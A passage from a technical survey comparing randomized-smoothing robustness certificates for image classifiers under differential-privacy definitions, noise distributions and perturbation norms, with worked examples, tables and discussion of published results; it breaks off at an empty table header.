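$$T(a)=\sup_{\varepsilon\in\mathbb R}\;e^{-\varepsilon}\left(1-\delta(\varepsilon)-a\right).$$

The conversion also works the other way, so the profile and the curve contain the same information. Dong, Roth and Su proved this for symmetric neighbour relations, where x is a neighbour of x′ whenever x′ is a neighbour of x. Saxena and colleagues extend it to asymmetric relations, such as "x′ is x with one record added". Asymmetric relations matter for training data but not for balls around an image.

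Their Theorem 4.1 goes from the profile to the label directly. For a single neighbour relation, the label is safe if

$$\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\left(p_A-\delta(\varepsilon)\right)+\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\left(1-p_B-\delta(\varepsilon)\right)>1 .$$

Both terms come from rearranging the definition of approximate DP. The inequality $p_A\le e^{\varepsilon}p'_A+\delta(\varepsilon)$ gives the left term as a lower bound on $p'_A$. Applying the same inequality to the event "any label but c" gives the other term as a lower bound on $1-p'_c$. If the two bounds add up to more than 1, then $p'_A$ exceeds $p'_c$.

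The maxima run over all real ε, including negative values, which matter most when the classifier is confident. In the running example at a distance of 2σ, both maxima occur at ε = −2.65, where δ is 0.946. Each term is then 0.628, which matches the half-space calculation. The terms sum to 1.26, so the label is safe. With ε restricted to nonnegative values, each term reaches at most 0.307, which is too small to certify the label at this distance.

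This certificate is tight for Gaussian noise. Saxena and colleagues claim the same for any mechanism in which some pair of neighbouring inputs attains the profile at every ε. They also point out that two papers from 2020 used similar formulas without noticing the link to privacy. One of these, *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, is the source of the upper pieces of the Laplace curve.

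Replacing the privacy profile δ(ε) with an upper bound, or searching over only a few values of ε, can shrink the certified radius but leaves it valid. In the running example, restricting ε to whole numbers reduces the radius from 2.33σ to 2.31σ.

### How many pairs a certificate needs

The other paper was *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020). An f-divergence is the average, under P, of a convex function f of the likelihood ratio Q/P. This f is unrelated to the f in f-DP, and Lyu and colleagues warn against confusing the two. Hockey-stick divergences are f-divergences, and Rényi divergences are simple transformations of f-divergences.

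As Rose and Oprea restate the method, one picks some divergences $D_1,\dots,D_n$ and calculates the largest value $\tau_i$ that each can take for a perturbation within the ball. Lumping all labels except A and B together, let p = ($p_A$, $p_B$, 1 − $p_A$ − $p_B$) be the clean probabilities. One then solves

$$\min_{q}\;q_A-q_B\qquad\text{subject to}\quad D_i(q\Vert p)\le\tau_i\ \text{ for all } i,$$

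where q runs over all possible triples of probabilities. If the minimum is positive, no perturbation in the ball can change the label. The problem is convex and has three unknowns, so a computer solves it almost instantly. With one Rényi divergence as the only constraint, it reproduces the lemma of Li and colleagues.

The quality of the certificate depends on the choice of divergences. Most choices, including Rényi divergences, do not give a tight certificate. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that hockey-stick divergences do, and that two are enough with well-chosen thresholds, one to limit how far A can fall and one to limit how far B can rise.

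With two labels, the thresholds coincide and a single (ε, δ) pair is enough. In the running example, substituting ε = 2.71 and δ = 0.35 into the complement condition for approximate DP, $e^{\varepsilon}(1-p_A+p_B)+2\delta<1$, gives the tight radius of 2.33σ.

More labels generally require two different pairs. For $p_A$ = 0.90 and $p_B$ = 0.01, the tight radius is 1.80σ, and the best thresholds are $e^{\varepsilon}$ = 2.0 for A and 13.1 for B. Using one pair for both labels would certify only 1.60σ. Rose and Oprea's restatement of the theorem requires the threshold for A to be at least as large as the one for B, but the inequality should point the other way. As printed, it forces the two thresholds to be equal in this example, which reduces the certified radius from 1.80σ to 1.60σ.

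Researchers still certify with Rényi divergences, even though two hockey-stick divergences are enough, mostly for computational reasons. Choosing the two thresholds requires knowing the largest hockey-stick divergence over the ball as a function of the threshold, and for many kinds of noise that function is hard to calculate. Yang and colleagues note that, for this reason, Dvijotham and colleagues used hockey-stick divergences only for Gaussian noise and Rényi divergences for the rest. Unlike Rényi divergences, hockey-stick divergences do not add up over independent coordinates, so Rose and Oprea have to integrate numerically for Laplace noise on many pixels. They advise using hockey-stick divergences wherever one can compute them and Rényi divergences of all orders where one cannot.

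### Gaussian noise under every definition

The table compares the routes for two classifiers with two labels each. One is the running example, and the other is much less confident, with $p_A$ = 0.70 and $p_B$ = 0.30.

| Route to the ℓ2 radius | $p_A$ = 0.99 | $p_A$ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure DP | 0 | 0 |
| Approximate DP, classical calibration, PixelDP's condition | 0.55σ | 0.14σ |
| zCDP converted to approximate DP, PixelDP's condition | 0.72σ | 0.14σ |
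| Approximate DP, exact calibration, PixelDP's condition | 1.32σ | 0.51σ |
| Rényi DP at the best order, or zCDP used directly | 1.91σ | 0.42σ |
| Gaussian DP, or the whole privacy profile (tight) | **2.33σ** | **0.52σ** |

Gaussian DP loses no relevant information here. It leaves out the dimension and direction of the perturbation, but only the length matters for Gaussian noise.

Rényi DP replaces the curve with upper bounds on averages, and the share of the best possible radius that it certifies hardly depends on the classifier: 80 per cent at $p_A$ = 0.70, 82 per cent at 0.99 and 84 per cent at 0.9999. As $p_A$ approaches ½, the share tends to √(2/π), about 0.80. For a small shift, the Rényi divergence depends on the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio, whereas the largest possible change in a label's probability depends on its mean absolute value. For a normal variable, the mean absolute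 value is √(2/π) times the root mean square. But the Rényi certificate must also hold for a variable that takes the values c and −c with equal probability, whose mean absolute value equals its root mean square.

PixelDP's condition with an exact calibration uses only one point of the privacy profile and the same ε ≥ 0 for both labels. The resulting radius is 43 per cent below the best possible at $p_A$ = 0.99 but only 3 per cent below it at 0.70, where it is larger than the Rényi radius. With two labels, the two routes give the same radius at a $p_A$ of about 0.91. Setting ε = 0 works well for a less confident classifier, and δ is then the largest change that the shift can cause in the probability of any event. At $p_A$ = 0.70, the corresponding tangent touches the Gaussian curve at a false-alarm rate of 0.40, close to the required 0.30. For the running example, the tangent touches at 0.25,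 far from the required 0.01.

So the common ranking, in which Rényi certificates improve on approximate DP, holds for PixelDP as published but not for approximate DP itself. The classical calibration loses most of the remaining radius. At $p_A$ = 0.70, its best choice is ε = 0.375 and δ = 0.026, which certifies a radius of 0.135σ. At that distance and the same ε, Gaussian noise satisfies approximate DP with δ = 0.00013, about 200 times smaller.

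Converting from zCDP avoids the classical formula and its restriction to ε ≤ 1, so it gives a somewhat larger radius at $p_A$ = 0.99. At $p_A$ = 0.70 the restriction no longer matters, and the advantage disappears. The conversion uses only moments to bound the probability of a large privacy loss, and for small shifts that bound is about as loose as the classical calibration.

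## How does the perturbation norm decide which definition certifies more?

Laplace noise satisfies pure DP, RDP and zCDP, so one can compare what each definition certifies for the same noise. In the running example, pure DP gives an ℓ1 radius twice as large as zCDP does. But under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, zCDP gives a radius 27 times as large as pure DP does for a 32-by-32 colour image.

### One kind of noise, three norms

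Suppose each of the d numbers in the input receives independent Laplace noise of scale b. As before, the pure DP parameter is ε = ‖Δ‖₁/b, to which each number contributes $|\Delta_i|/b$. For zCDP, Bun and Steinke's general bound turns each contribution into half its square, and the contributions again add up:

$$\rho=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\Delta_i^2}{2b^2}=\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2}{2b^2}.$$

The guarantee for the same noise therefore depends on the ℓ1 norm under pure DP and on the ℓ2 norm under zCDP. Gaussian noise with σ = b has the same formula for ρ.

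The running example's thresholds are 3.91 for ε and 1.82 for ρ, so the label is safe if ‖Δ‖₁ < 3.91b or ‖Δ‖₂ < 1.91b. A radius in another norm depends on the largest ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm of any perturbation in the ball. In an ℓ2 ball of radius r, the largest ℓ1 norm is √d·r, reached when every number changes by the same amount. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius r, the largest ℓ1 norm is dr and the largest ℓ2 norm is √d·r. The table gives the resulting radii for d = 3,072.

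| Guarantee for Laplace noise | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure DP | **3.91b** | 0.071b | 0.0013b |
| zCDP, from Bun and Steinke's bound | 1.91b | 1.91b | 0.034b |
| zCDP, with the smallest valid ρ | 2.76b | **1.92b** | **0.035b** |
| Rényi divergence at all orders | **3.91b** | **1.92b** | **0.035b** |

Pure DP does badly under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ because it doesn't account for cancellation. With b = 1, a perturbation that changes each of the 3,072 pixel values by 0.01 has ε = 30.72. The privacy loss reaches 30.72 only if every noise value has the opposite sign to the change in its pixel value, which has probability 2⁻³⁰⁷². Each pixel value contributes a loss between −0.01 and 0.01 and is almost as likely to lower the total as to raise it. The total has a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.55. Certifying this perturbation requires noise of scale 7.9 under pure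 DP but only 0.29 under zCDP. Pixel intensities run from 0 to 1, so noise of scale 7.9 would obscure the image.

The same thing happens in database privacy when an analyst publishes many noisy statistics about the same people. The total ε under pure DP and the total ρ under zCDP both grow in proportion to the number of statistics. Because ρ is proportional to the square of the distance, the equivalent distance under zCDP grows only with the square root of that number.

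If a perturbation changes a single pixel, there is nothing to cancel and pure DP is exact. If it changes k pixels equally, pure DP certifies a change of 3.91b/k in each and zCDP certifies 1.91b/√k, so pure DP certifies more for up to four pixels and zCDP certifies more from five onwards. The crossover occurs at a larger k for more confident classifiers. With two labels, zCDP begins to certify more at two pixels when $p_A$ = 0.70 and at eight when $p_A$ = 0.9999.

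One can also express the crossover as a value of p in the ℓp norm, where ‖Δ‖ₚ is the p-th root of the sum of the $|\Delta_i|^p$. For p between 1 and 2, a perturbation's ℓ2 norm is at most its ℓp norm, but its ℓ1 norm can be $d^{1-1/p}$ times its ℓp norm. For the running example with d = 3,072, pure DP gives the larger radius only when p is below about 1.1.

The Rényi curve at all orders matches the better definition in every column, so there is no need to choose one in advance. Very high orders give the pure DP radius and orders near 1.4 give the zCDP radius. With more than two labels, pure DP can still certify a larger radius than the Rényi lemma, so it is worth computing both and keeping the larger.

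A better proof could not raise the ℓ2 radius for Laplace noise much. When a perturbation spreads over thousands of pixels, the privacy loss is close to normal because it is a sum of many small independent terms. Laplace noise of scale b then acts almost exactly like Gaussian noise with σ = b, whose tight radius is 2.33b. But the Laplace noise has standard deviation √2·b, and Gaussian noise with that standard deviation certifies an ℓ2 radius about 1.4 times as large.

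### Noise shaped like the ℓ∞ ball

Laplace noise gives a dimension-free radius in the ℓ1 norm because the log of its density is proportional to the ℓ1 norm. Zheng and colleagues tried the analogous density for ℓ∞,

$$q(z)\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z\rVert_\infty}{\sigma}\right),$$

which they call the exponential mechanism. By the triangle inequality, it satisfies pure DP with ε = ‖Δ‖∞/σ. In the running example, the label is safe within an ℓ∞ radius of 3.91σ, whatever the dimension.

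The size of the noise grows with the dimension. The points whose largest coordinate is Z form the surface of a cube, and its area grows as $Z^{d-1}$, so the noise nearly always lands far from the centre even though the density is highest there. Zheng and colleagues calculate that the largest coordinate is dσ on average. To draw a sample, they pick a half-width R from a gamma distribution and then a point uniformly from the cube $[-R,R]^d$. With σ = 1 and d = 3,072, the typical cube is more than 6,000 units wide.

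Gaussian noise has the opposite profile. Its tight ℓ∞ radius is 2.33σ/√d, or 0.042σ for d = 3,072. However, the largest of the 3,072 noise values averages only about 3.7σ, and this average grows no faster than the square root of log d.

The comparison between the two depends on how one measures the noise, as the running example shows.

| ℓ∞ radius divided by | Gaussian noise, tight | Exponential mechanism, pure DP |
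|---|---|---|
| The scale parameter σ | 0.042 | **3.91** |
| The expected largest coordinate | **0.011** | 0.0013 |
| The standard deviation of one coordinate | **0.042** | 0.0022 |

Zheng and colleagues measure noise by its expected largest coordinate, because networks become less accurate as the noise grows. By this measure, for a fixed radius and ρ, the exponential mechanism needs noise of order d and Gaussian noise needs order √(d log d). Comparing scale parameters would reverse the ranking, but the scale parameter indicates little about how badly the noise degrades an image. Comparing standard deviations increases Gaussian noise's advantage from a factor of 9 to a factor of 19, because the logarithmic factor drops out.

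Their experiments agree with the theory. They recorded the ℓ∞ radius at which each kind of noise certified roughly 40 to 60 per cent of test images. On CIFAR-10, this radius was 0.006 for Gaussian noise and 0.00015 for the exponential mechanism. On ImageNet, where d = 150,528, the radii were 0.0011 and 0.000007. The advantage of Gaussian noise therefore grows from a factor of 40 to about 160 as the images get larger. Even the Gaussian radii are small, since one step on the usual 256-level intensity scale is 0.0039.

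The comparison is a little unfair to the exponential mechanism because Zheng and colleagues certified both kinds of noise through ρ. In the running example, this gives the exponential mechanism an ℓ∞ radius of 1.91σ, while pure DP gives 3.91σ. Even doubling the radius would not close a gap of 40. Little more can be gained beyond pure DP, because the privacy loss depends only on the few largest noise values and so lacks the many independent terms that could cancel. For large d, the 3.91σ radius is practically tight.

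The density of Laplace noise is unrelated to the ℓ∞ norm. At the same standard deviation, Laplace noise certifies a smaller ℓ∞ radius than the exponential mechanism under pure DP, but a radius 11 times as large under zCDP. The benefit of cancellation mattered more here than matching the shape of the noise to the norm.

### A radius from δ alone

The exponential mechanism is much better suited to ℓ1 perturbations. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* derives an ℓ1 radius of 2dσ($p_A$ − ½) for it, which is 0.98dσ in the running example, almost as large as the expected magnitude of the noise's largest coordinate. A sample of this noise is a uniform draw from a cube of random size, so one could just as well fix the size and use uniform noise.

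Uniform noise on [−γ, γ] in each coordinate gets no radius from pure DP, RDP or zCDP, because any shift makes some previously impossible outputs possible. Approximate DP still applies, because δ can cover those outputs. With ε = 0, the smallest valid δ is the total variation distance, which is the largest amount by which the shift can change the probability of any event. Rose and Oprea give it in closed form:

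$$\delta=1-\prod_{i=1}^{d}\left(1-\frac{|\Delta_i|}{2\gamma}\right)_{\!+}\;\le\;\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert_1}{2\gamma}.$$

The subscript + replaces negative values by zero. The product is the probability that the noisy input lands where the original cube of possible outputs overlaps the shifted one. When ε = 0, the complement condition for approximate DP reduces to $p_A-p_B>2\delta$, which gives the ℓ1 radius

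$$r=\gamma\,(p_A-p_B).$$

In the running example this is the tight radius, 0.98γ, with δ close to 0.49. A larger ε does not increase the radius, because the likelihood ratio is infinite outside the overlap and no finite ε can reduce the δ needed there. Rose and Oprea prove that $p_A-p_B>2\delta$ is both necessary and sufficient for a defence that has a privacy profile of the same shape and trains on random subsets of the data.

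Uniform noise does poorly under the other norms because small changes to many pixels add up almost linearly in δ, just as they do in the ε of pure DP. For d = 3,072, the radius in the running example falls to 0.024γ in ℓ2 and 0.00044γ in ℓ∞. A better definition recovered the lost radius for Laplace noise, but no definition can do so for uniform noise, because the loss comes from the noise itself. Shifting one pixel's uniform density by a small amount h changes some event's probability in proportion to h, and a classifier that checks whether any pixel has left its old range detects nearly all of these changes at once.

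### Which noise suits which norm

The choice of noise is less obvious for ℓ1, because pure DP is exact for Laplace noise and δ alone is exact for uniform noise. The table compares the tight ℓ1 radii for two labels, in units of the noise's per-coordinate standard deviation.

| $p_A$ | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | **0.69** | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | **1.39** | 1.28 | 1.14 |
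| 0.99 | 1.70 | 2.33 | **2.77** |
| 0.999 | 1.73 | 3.09 | **4.39** |

Laplace noise suits very confident classifiers, because its radius grows with the logarithm of 1/(1 − $p_A$). The radius for uniform noise cannot exceed γ, but it is larger than the Laplace radius when the classifier is only fairly confident.

In practice, the cases where the base classifier has only fairly high confidence seem to matter more. Yang and colleagues trained networks with each kind of noise, and uniform noise certified more images than Laplace noise at every ℓ1 radius they report. On CIFAR-10, uniform noise certified 70 per cent of test images at a radius of 0.5, against 61 per cent for Laplace noise, and 18 per cent at a radius of 4, against 3 per cent. On ImageNet, the figures were 55 against 48 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and 25 against 14 per cent at a radius of 4. A large radius calls for more noise, which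 lowers the base classifier's confidence, and that probably explains why uniform noise still leads at a radius of 4.

Rose and Oprea compared uniform, Laplace and Gaussian noise at equal standard deviation on MNIST, for an attacker who alters training images instead of test images. Uniform noise was competitive only for ℓ1 changes, and only when the attacker had altered less than about 1.2 per cent of the training set. Laplace noise narrowly beat Gaussian noise for ℓ1 changes once that share reached 1.5 per cent. Gaussian noise was best under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Rose and Oprea note that this agrees with Yang and colleagues' results for altered test images. Because the threat is different, the comparison is better evidence for which noise works best under each norm than for the exact point at which one noise overtakes another.

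Yang and colleagues also explain these rankings geometrically. If the noise is uniform on a convex shape of volume 1, a shift can raise a label's probability by at most the volume of the shifted shape that lies outside the original. The best shape minimizes this volume for the worst shift the attacker may choose. For ℓ1, the worst shift is along a single axis. When a cube of side 1 moves by h along an axis, a volume of h lies outside the original. The Loomis–Whitney inequality, which relates a body's volume to its shadows along the axes, implies that no other shape does better. For a ball of the same volume, about 1.65h lies outside in high dimension.

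For ℓ∞, the attacker can move every coordinate by h at once. For small h, the volume of the shifted cube outside the original is about dh, while for the ball it is only about 1.65√d·h. With d = 3,072, these volumes are 3,072h and 91h. The exponential mechanism and Gaussian noise differ in the same way, because the first has constant density on the surfaces of cubes and the second on spheres. Yang and colleagues proved a general theorem that, for a suitable notion of "optimal", the best noise for a norm has level sets in the shape of that norm's Wulff crystal. Physicists introduced this shape in 1901 as the one that minimizes a crystal's surface energy.

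No shape avoids the factor of √d under ℓ∞. Suppose a shape is shifted by moving each coordinate up or down by h. The volume that ends up outside the original shape, averaged over all such shifts, is at least 0.35 times the surface area times h. Among shapes of volume 1, the ball has the smallest surface area, about 4.1√d. For any convex shape of volume 1, the worst shift therefore puts a volume of at least 1.46√d·h outside the original, so the ball is within 13 per cent of the best possible.

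### The dimension barrier

The geometric argument covers only uniform noise on convex shapes and small shifts. Zheng and colleagues claim a result for every kind of additive noise. In their theorem, any noise that keeps ρ fixed over an ℓp ball of radius r, with p ≥ 2, must have an expected largest coordinate of order at least

$$\frac{r\,d^{\frac12-\frac1p}}{\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

The bound does not depend on the dimension d for ℓ2, but it includes a factor of √d for ℓ∞. Gaussian noise comes within a factor of order √(log d) of this bound for every p ≥ 2. Ignoring constants, that factor is about 2.8 for CIFAR-10 and 3.5 for ImageNet. On this basis, the paper concludes that Gaussian noise is appropriate for ℓ∞ as well as ℓ2.

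Their proof has a gap. They reduce the ℓ∞ case to mechanisms on images whose pixels are all 0 or r/2, and claim the lower bound for every such mechanism, including ones that do more than add noise. But a mechanism that ignores its input and always outputs r/4 in every pixel has ρ = 0 and an error of only r/4 per pixel, however large d is. The privacy lemma they use applies only when the error is at most a tenth of the gap between the two pixel values, and they omit that condition.

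One can nevertheless prove the factor of √d for ℓ∞ label certificates without using any privacy definition. For any noise with mean zero, let s be the root mean square of its coordinates' standard deviations.

1. Pick a direction v whose entries are all +1 or −1. Over all such directions, the variance of the dot product v·η, where η is the noise, averages ds². At least one direction therefore has a variance of at most ds².
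2. Let the base classifier return A at a point z whenever v·(z − x) is below 9.95√d·s, and B otherwise. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, a random variable exceeds its mean by k standard deviations with probability at most 1/(1 + k²). So A has probability at least 0.99 at the clean input.
3. An attacker who moves every pixel by r in the direction of v raises the mean of v·(z − x) by dr. Once dr reaches 10.95√d·s, the mean is at least one standard deviation past the boundary, and A has probability at most ½.

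A certificate based only on $p_A$ = 0.99 therefore cannot exceed an ℓ∞ radius of 10.95s/√d, whatever the noise distribution. Gaussian noise already reaches 2.33s/√d, so at this confidence a better distribution could improve the radius by a factor of at most 4.7, regardless of d.

Like the theorem of Zheng and colleagues, this argument limits the radius relative to the noise. It leaves open whether one could add √d times as much noise and still classify the images. Yang and colleagues make this objection to Zheng's theorem, and add that its definition of robustness is non-standard and has no implications for ordinary certificates. Uniform noise supports their point about the definition, since it has a valid ℓ1 certificate even though its ρ is infinite.

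Several papers from 2020 proved versions of the barrier. According to Yang and colleagues, Blum and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, any noise that certifies an ℓp norm with p > 2 must be large in each component. Kumar and colleagues showed that certain families of noise lose a factor that depends on d when they certify ℓ∞. Yang and colleagues showed that smoothing cannot achieve nontrivial certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radii of order 1/√d or more if the certificate uses only the probabilities of labels on randomly perturbed inputs. They describe this result as stronger than the other two because it covers any noise distribution and directly limits the accuracy of the certified classifier. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, also credit proofs to Hayes and to Wu and colleagues.

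Li, Zhang and colleagues observe that the probability of the correct label under noise is nearly the same across datasets with different image sizes. The ℓ2 radius therefore stays about constant, and the ℓ∞ radius shrinks as 1/√d. The barrier would matter less if base classifiers became more confident as images got larger.

### Measuring the classifier a second time

The classifier in the three-step argument has a flat boundary about ten standard deviations from the clean input. The value of $p_A$ is consistent with that boundary, but a further measurement might rule it out. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the probability $Q_A$ that the base classifier returns A under a second noise distribution. The certificate then only has to hold for base classifiers that match both $p_A$ and $Q_A$.

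Finding the worst such classifier means solving a linear programme with a variable for every point in space. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the solution when there is one constraint. When there are two, binary search and one-dimensional numerical integration can solve the dual problem, which has only two unknowns.

With two labels, one extra measurement can in principle be enough for the certificate to give the true radius of a particular smoothed classifier. This happens when the second distribution covers exactly the region where the base classifier returns A, because $Q_A = 1$ and $p_A$ together then determine that region. Nobody knows the decision region of a deep network well enough to choose such a distribution.

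Their main theorem uses a more realistic choice. It concludes that the ℓ2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d, which gives an ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.02σ however large the image. It rests on three assumptions:

- The base classifier is correct on all noisy inputs within a distance T of the clean one, apart from a set of probability zero. T is the distance that Gaussian noise stays within with some fixed probability, so it is close to σ√d. They call this property concentration.
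- The smoothing noise is a "generalized Gaussian", with density proportional to $\lVert z\rVert_2^{-2k}\exp(-\lVert z\rVert_2^2/(2\sigma'^2))$, where k is just below d/2 and σ′ is set so that the root-mean-square length is the same as for ordinary Gaussian noise.
- The dimension is sufficiently large.

The unusual noise is necessary because ordinary Gaussian noise has almost constant length in high dimensions. On ImageNet, its squared length varies by only about 0.4 per cent around the mean of dσ². A shift is nearly perpendicular to almost every noise sample, so its squared length adds to that of the noise. If the shift is any fixed fraction of σ√d, nearly every noisy copy of the shifted input lands outside the ball where the classifier is known to be correct. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that no certification method can reach a radius proportional to √d with ordinary Gaussian noise.

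Noise vectors drawn from the generalized Gaussian vary more in length. With k = d/2 − 4, the value used on ImageNet, the squared length has the same mean as the Gaussian's, but its standard deviation is 50 per cent of that mean, and more than half of the draws are shorter than σ√d. For very large d, more than half still land inside the ball of radius σ√d after a shift of up to about 0.29σ√d, and because the label is A everywhere in the ball, A keeps its majority.

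For a small colour image with d = 3,072, the guaranteed 0.02σ√d is only 1.1σ, less than the 2.33σ obtained from $p_A$ alone in the running example. For ImageNet it is 7.8σ. The concentration assumption is also most plausible on ImageNet, where Li, Zhang and colleagues report that a well-trained network may satisfy it for a significant portion of inputs. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they got better results with a second generalized Gaussian with a smaller variance.

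The assumption is hard to verify from samples. If the base classifier is correct on all of 100,000 noisy copies from inside the ball, we can conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence only that $Q_A$ is at least 0.99993. In any high dimension, a flat boundary 3.8σ from the clean input is consistent with that result, because noise inside the ball crosses the boundary with a probability of at most about 0.00007. Moving the input 3.8σ towards such a boundary reduces A's probability to ½. The certified ℓ2 radius therefore cannot exceed 3.8σ, however large d is, unless $p_A$ is above about 0.999. Using 800,000 samples would raise this limit only to 4.3σ.

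This is consistent with the simulations of Li, Zhang and colleagues, in which sampling error quickly suppresses the √d growth. They simulate a classifier with $p_A$ = 0.6, whose radius from $p_A$ alone is 0.25σ. In every dimension they try, using both measurements still gives a larger radius, which increases with the number of samples.

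## What do the certificates amount to on real images?

Every formula so far treats $p_A$ and $p_B$ as known. In practice, they are estimated from a finite number of noisy copies of the input, so a certificate can be wrong. The standard procedure, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, keeps the probability of a wrong certificate below a chosen level β, usually 0.001.

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the guess for A.
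2. Run it on n fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how many return A.
3. Compute a lower bound on $p_A$ from this second count that exceeds the true value with probability at most β.
4. If the bound is above ½, set $p_B$ to one minus the bound, insert both numbers in the formula and return the label with its radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The bound in step 3 is the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, which is the value of $p_A$ at which a count at least this high would occur with probability β. If 99,000 of the 100,000 runs return A, the bound is 0.989 and the tight Gaussian radius is 2.29σ, close to the 2.33σ for a known $p_A$ of 0.99. If 99 of 100 runs return A, the proportion is the same, but the bound falls to 0.911 and the radius to 1.35σ.

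Step 2 needs fresh noise because the label that won the first 100 runs may have led partly by chance. A wrong guess in step 1 does not make the certificate less reliable, because the wrong label's true probability is at most ½. Its lower bound therefore exceeds ½ with probability at most β, so the procedure nearly always abstains.

PixelDP can also average scores instead of counting votes, in which case Lecuyer and colleagues bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality or a similar result. This works for any scores between 0 and 1 but can be much looser than a Clopper–Pearson bound on vote counts. With 10 labels, 300 runs and 95 per cent confidence, the Hoeffding margin is 0.10, so the lower bound on $p_A$ cannot exceed 0.90 even if every run agrees. Clopper–Pearson gives 0.98 with the same allowance for error.

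The sampling failure probability β is separate from the δ of approximate DP, and more runs can reduce β but not δ. According to Lecuyer and colleagues, an attacker can raise the chance of a false certificate only by submitting the same input many times or by controlling the random numbers.

With β = 0.001, a test set of 10,000 images could contain about ten false certificates. Cohen and colleagues therefore report an "approximate" certified accuracy, which is the share of images that their procedure certifies and labels correctly. They also derive a correction, which gives a lower bound of 48 per cent for 500 images and an approximate certified accuracy of 49 per cent.

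### The ceiling set by sampling

If all n runs agree, the Clopper–Pearson bound is $\beta^{1/n}$, because n agreements in a row have probability $p_A^n$. For n = 100,000 and β = 0.001 this is 0.999931, and the tight Gaussian radius is

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(0.001^{1/100{,}000}\right)=3.81\sigma .$$

A base classifier that always returns A also gets this radius, although no perturbation can change its label. The table gives the largest radius each formula can certify at β = 0.001.

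| Runs, all agreeing | Bound on $p_A$ | Laplace, pure DP | Gaussian, PixelDP | Gaussian, Rényi | Gaussian, tight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 4.29b | 0.56σ | 2.03σ | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 6.58b | 0.57σ | 2.67σ | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 8.89b | 0.57σ | 3.23σ | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 11.19b | 0.57σ | 3.72σ | 4.35σ |

Extra runs increase the pure DP radius most. This radius grows with the logarithm of 1/(1 − $p_A$), so ten times as many runs always add 2.30b. The tight and Rényi radii for Gaussian noise grow roughly as the square root of that logarithm. The PixelDP radius grows almost not at all because it is limited to 0.57σ.

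A tight radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 agreeing runs, and 5σ would take 24 million. Higher confidence, by contrast, lowers the ceiling only slightly. With 100,000 runs, reducing β from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers it from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

### Three formulas on the same network

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Lecuyer and colleagues measured it for networks that add Gaussian noise after the first convolution. They designed each network to satisfy (1, 0.05)-DP for perturbations up to a chosen size L, which sets the noise's standard deviation σ to 2.54L.

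The ImageNet classifier was the Inception network with the noisy autoencoder in front. Inception alone classifies 77.5 per cent of the images correctly. With L = 0.1 (σ = 0.25), accuracy on clean images was 68.3 per cent and certified accuracy was 59 per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 0.09. With L = 0.3 (σ = 0.76), clean accuracy was 57.7 per cent and certified accuracy was 40 per cent at a radius of 0.2.

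On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network had a clean accuracy of 95.5 per cent without noise and 87.0 per cent with L = 0.1. With L = 0.1, its certified accuracy was about 60 per cent at a radius of 0.1. Beyond a radius of 0.14, the network with L = 0.3 certified more images, probably because the calibration cannot certify any radius above 0.145 at σ = 0.25.

The ImageNet network with L = 0.1 also kept its accuracy above 60 per cent against actual attacks of size 0.5, which reduced undefended Inception to 11 per cent. It may therefore be robust to attacks much larger than its certificates cover, but a stronger attack method could still succeed at those sizes.

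Li and colleagues tested their Rényi radius on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They took 95 per cent confidence bounds on both $p_A$ and $p_B$ and multiplied the resulting accuracy by 0.95 to allow for sampling failures. A reviewer of the paper tentatively read one plot as showing a certified accuracy of about 70 per cent on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because it would require an ℓ2 radius of 8.4. Even if 100,000 runs all agreed, the formula would give that radius only for σ above 2.6, with pixel intensities between 0 and 1.

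The cleanest comparison of the formulas comes from Cohen and colleagues, who applied all three to the same ImageNet network and noise (σ = 0.25), so any difference comes from the formula alone. The tight formula gave the highest certified accuracy. Its radii were much larger than those from Lecuyer and colleagues' formula and moderately larger than those from Li and colleagues' formula. To show why, the next table lists the share of noisy copies that must return A before each formula certifies a given radius at σ = 0.25, with $p_B=1-p_A$.

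| ℓ2 radius | PixelDP | Rényi | Tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90.5% | 69.2% | 65.5% |
| 0.25 | Impossible | 89.3% | 84.1% |
| 0.50 | Impossible | 99.3% | 97.7% |
| 0.75 | Impossible | 99.98% | 99.87% |

The better formula therefore helps the images whose vote share falls between the values in two columns. The range between the Rényi and tight values is narrow, and few images may lie in it if most have a vote share near 1.

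Cohen and colleagues misprint the Rényi formula in their appendix, so anyone repeating the comparison should take it from Li and colleagues' own paper. The misprinted version has the exponent 1 − α instead of 1/(1 − α), and a factor of ½ outside the power. In the running example it gives 3.50σ at order 3, well above the tight radius, and it grows without limit as the order rises. The published plots evidently use the correct formula.

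### The 2019 accuracies

Cohen and colleagues also reported certified accuracies for the tight formula at several noise levels. They used a 50-layer residual network on 500 ImageNet images and a 110-layer one on the full CIFAR-10 test set. The table gives these accuracies as percentages, and the column for radius 0 shows ordinary accuracy.

| Data | σ | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
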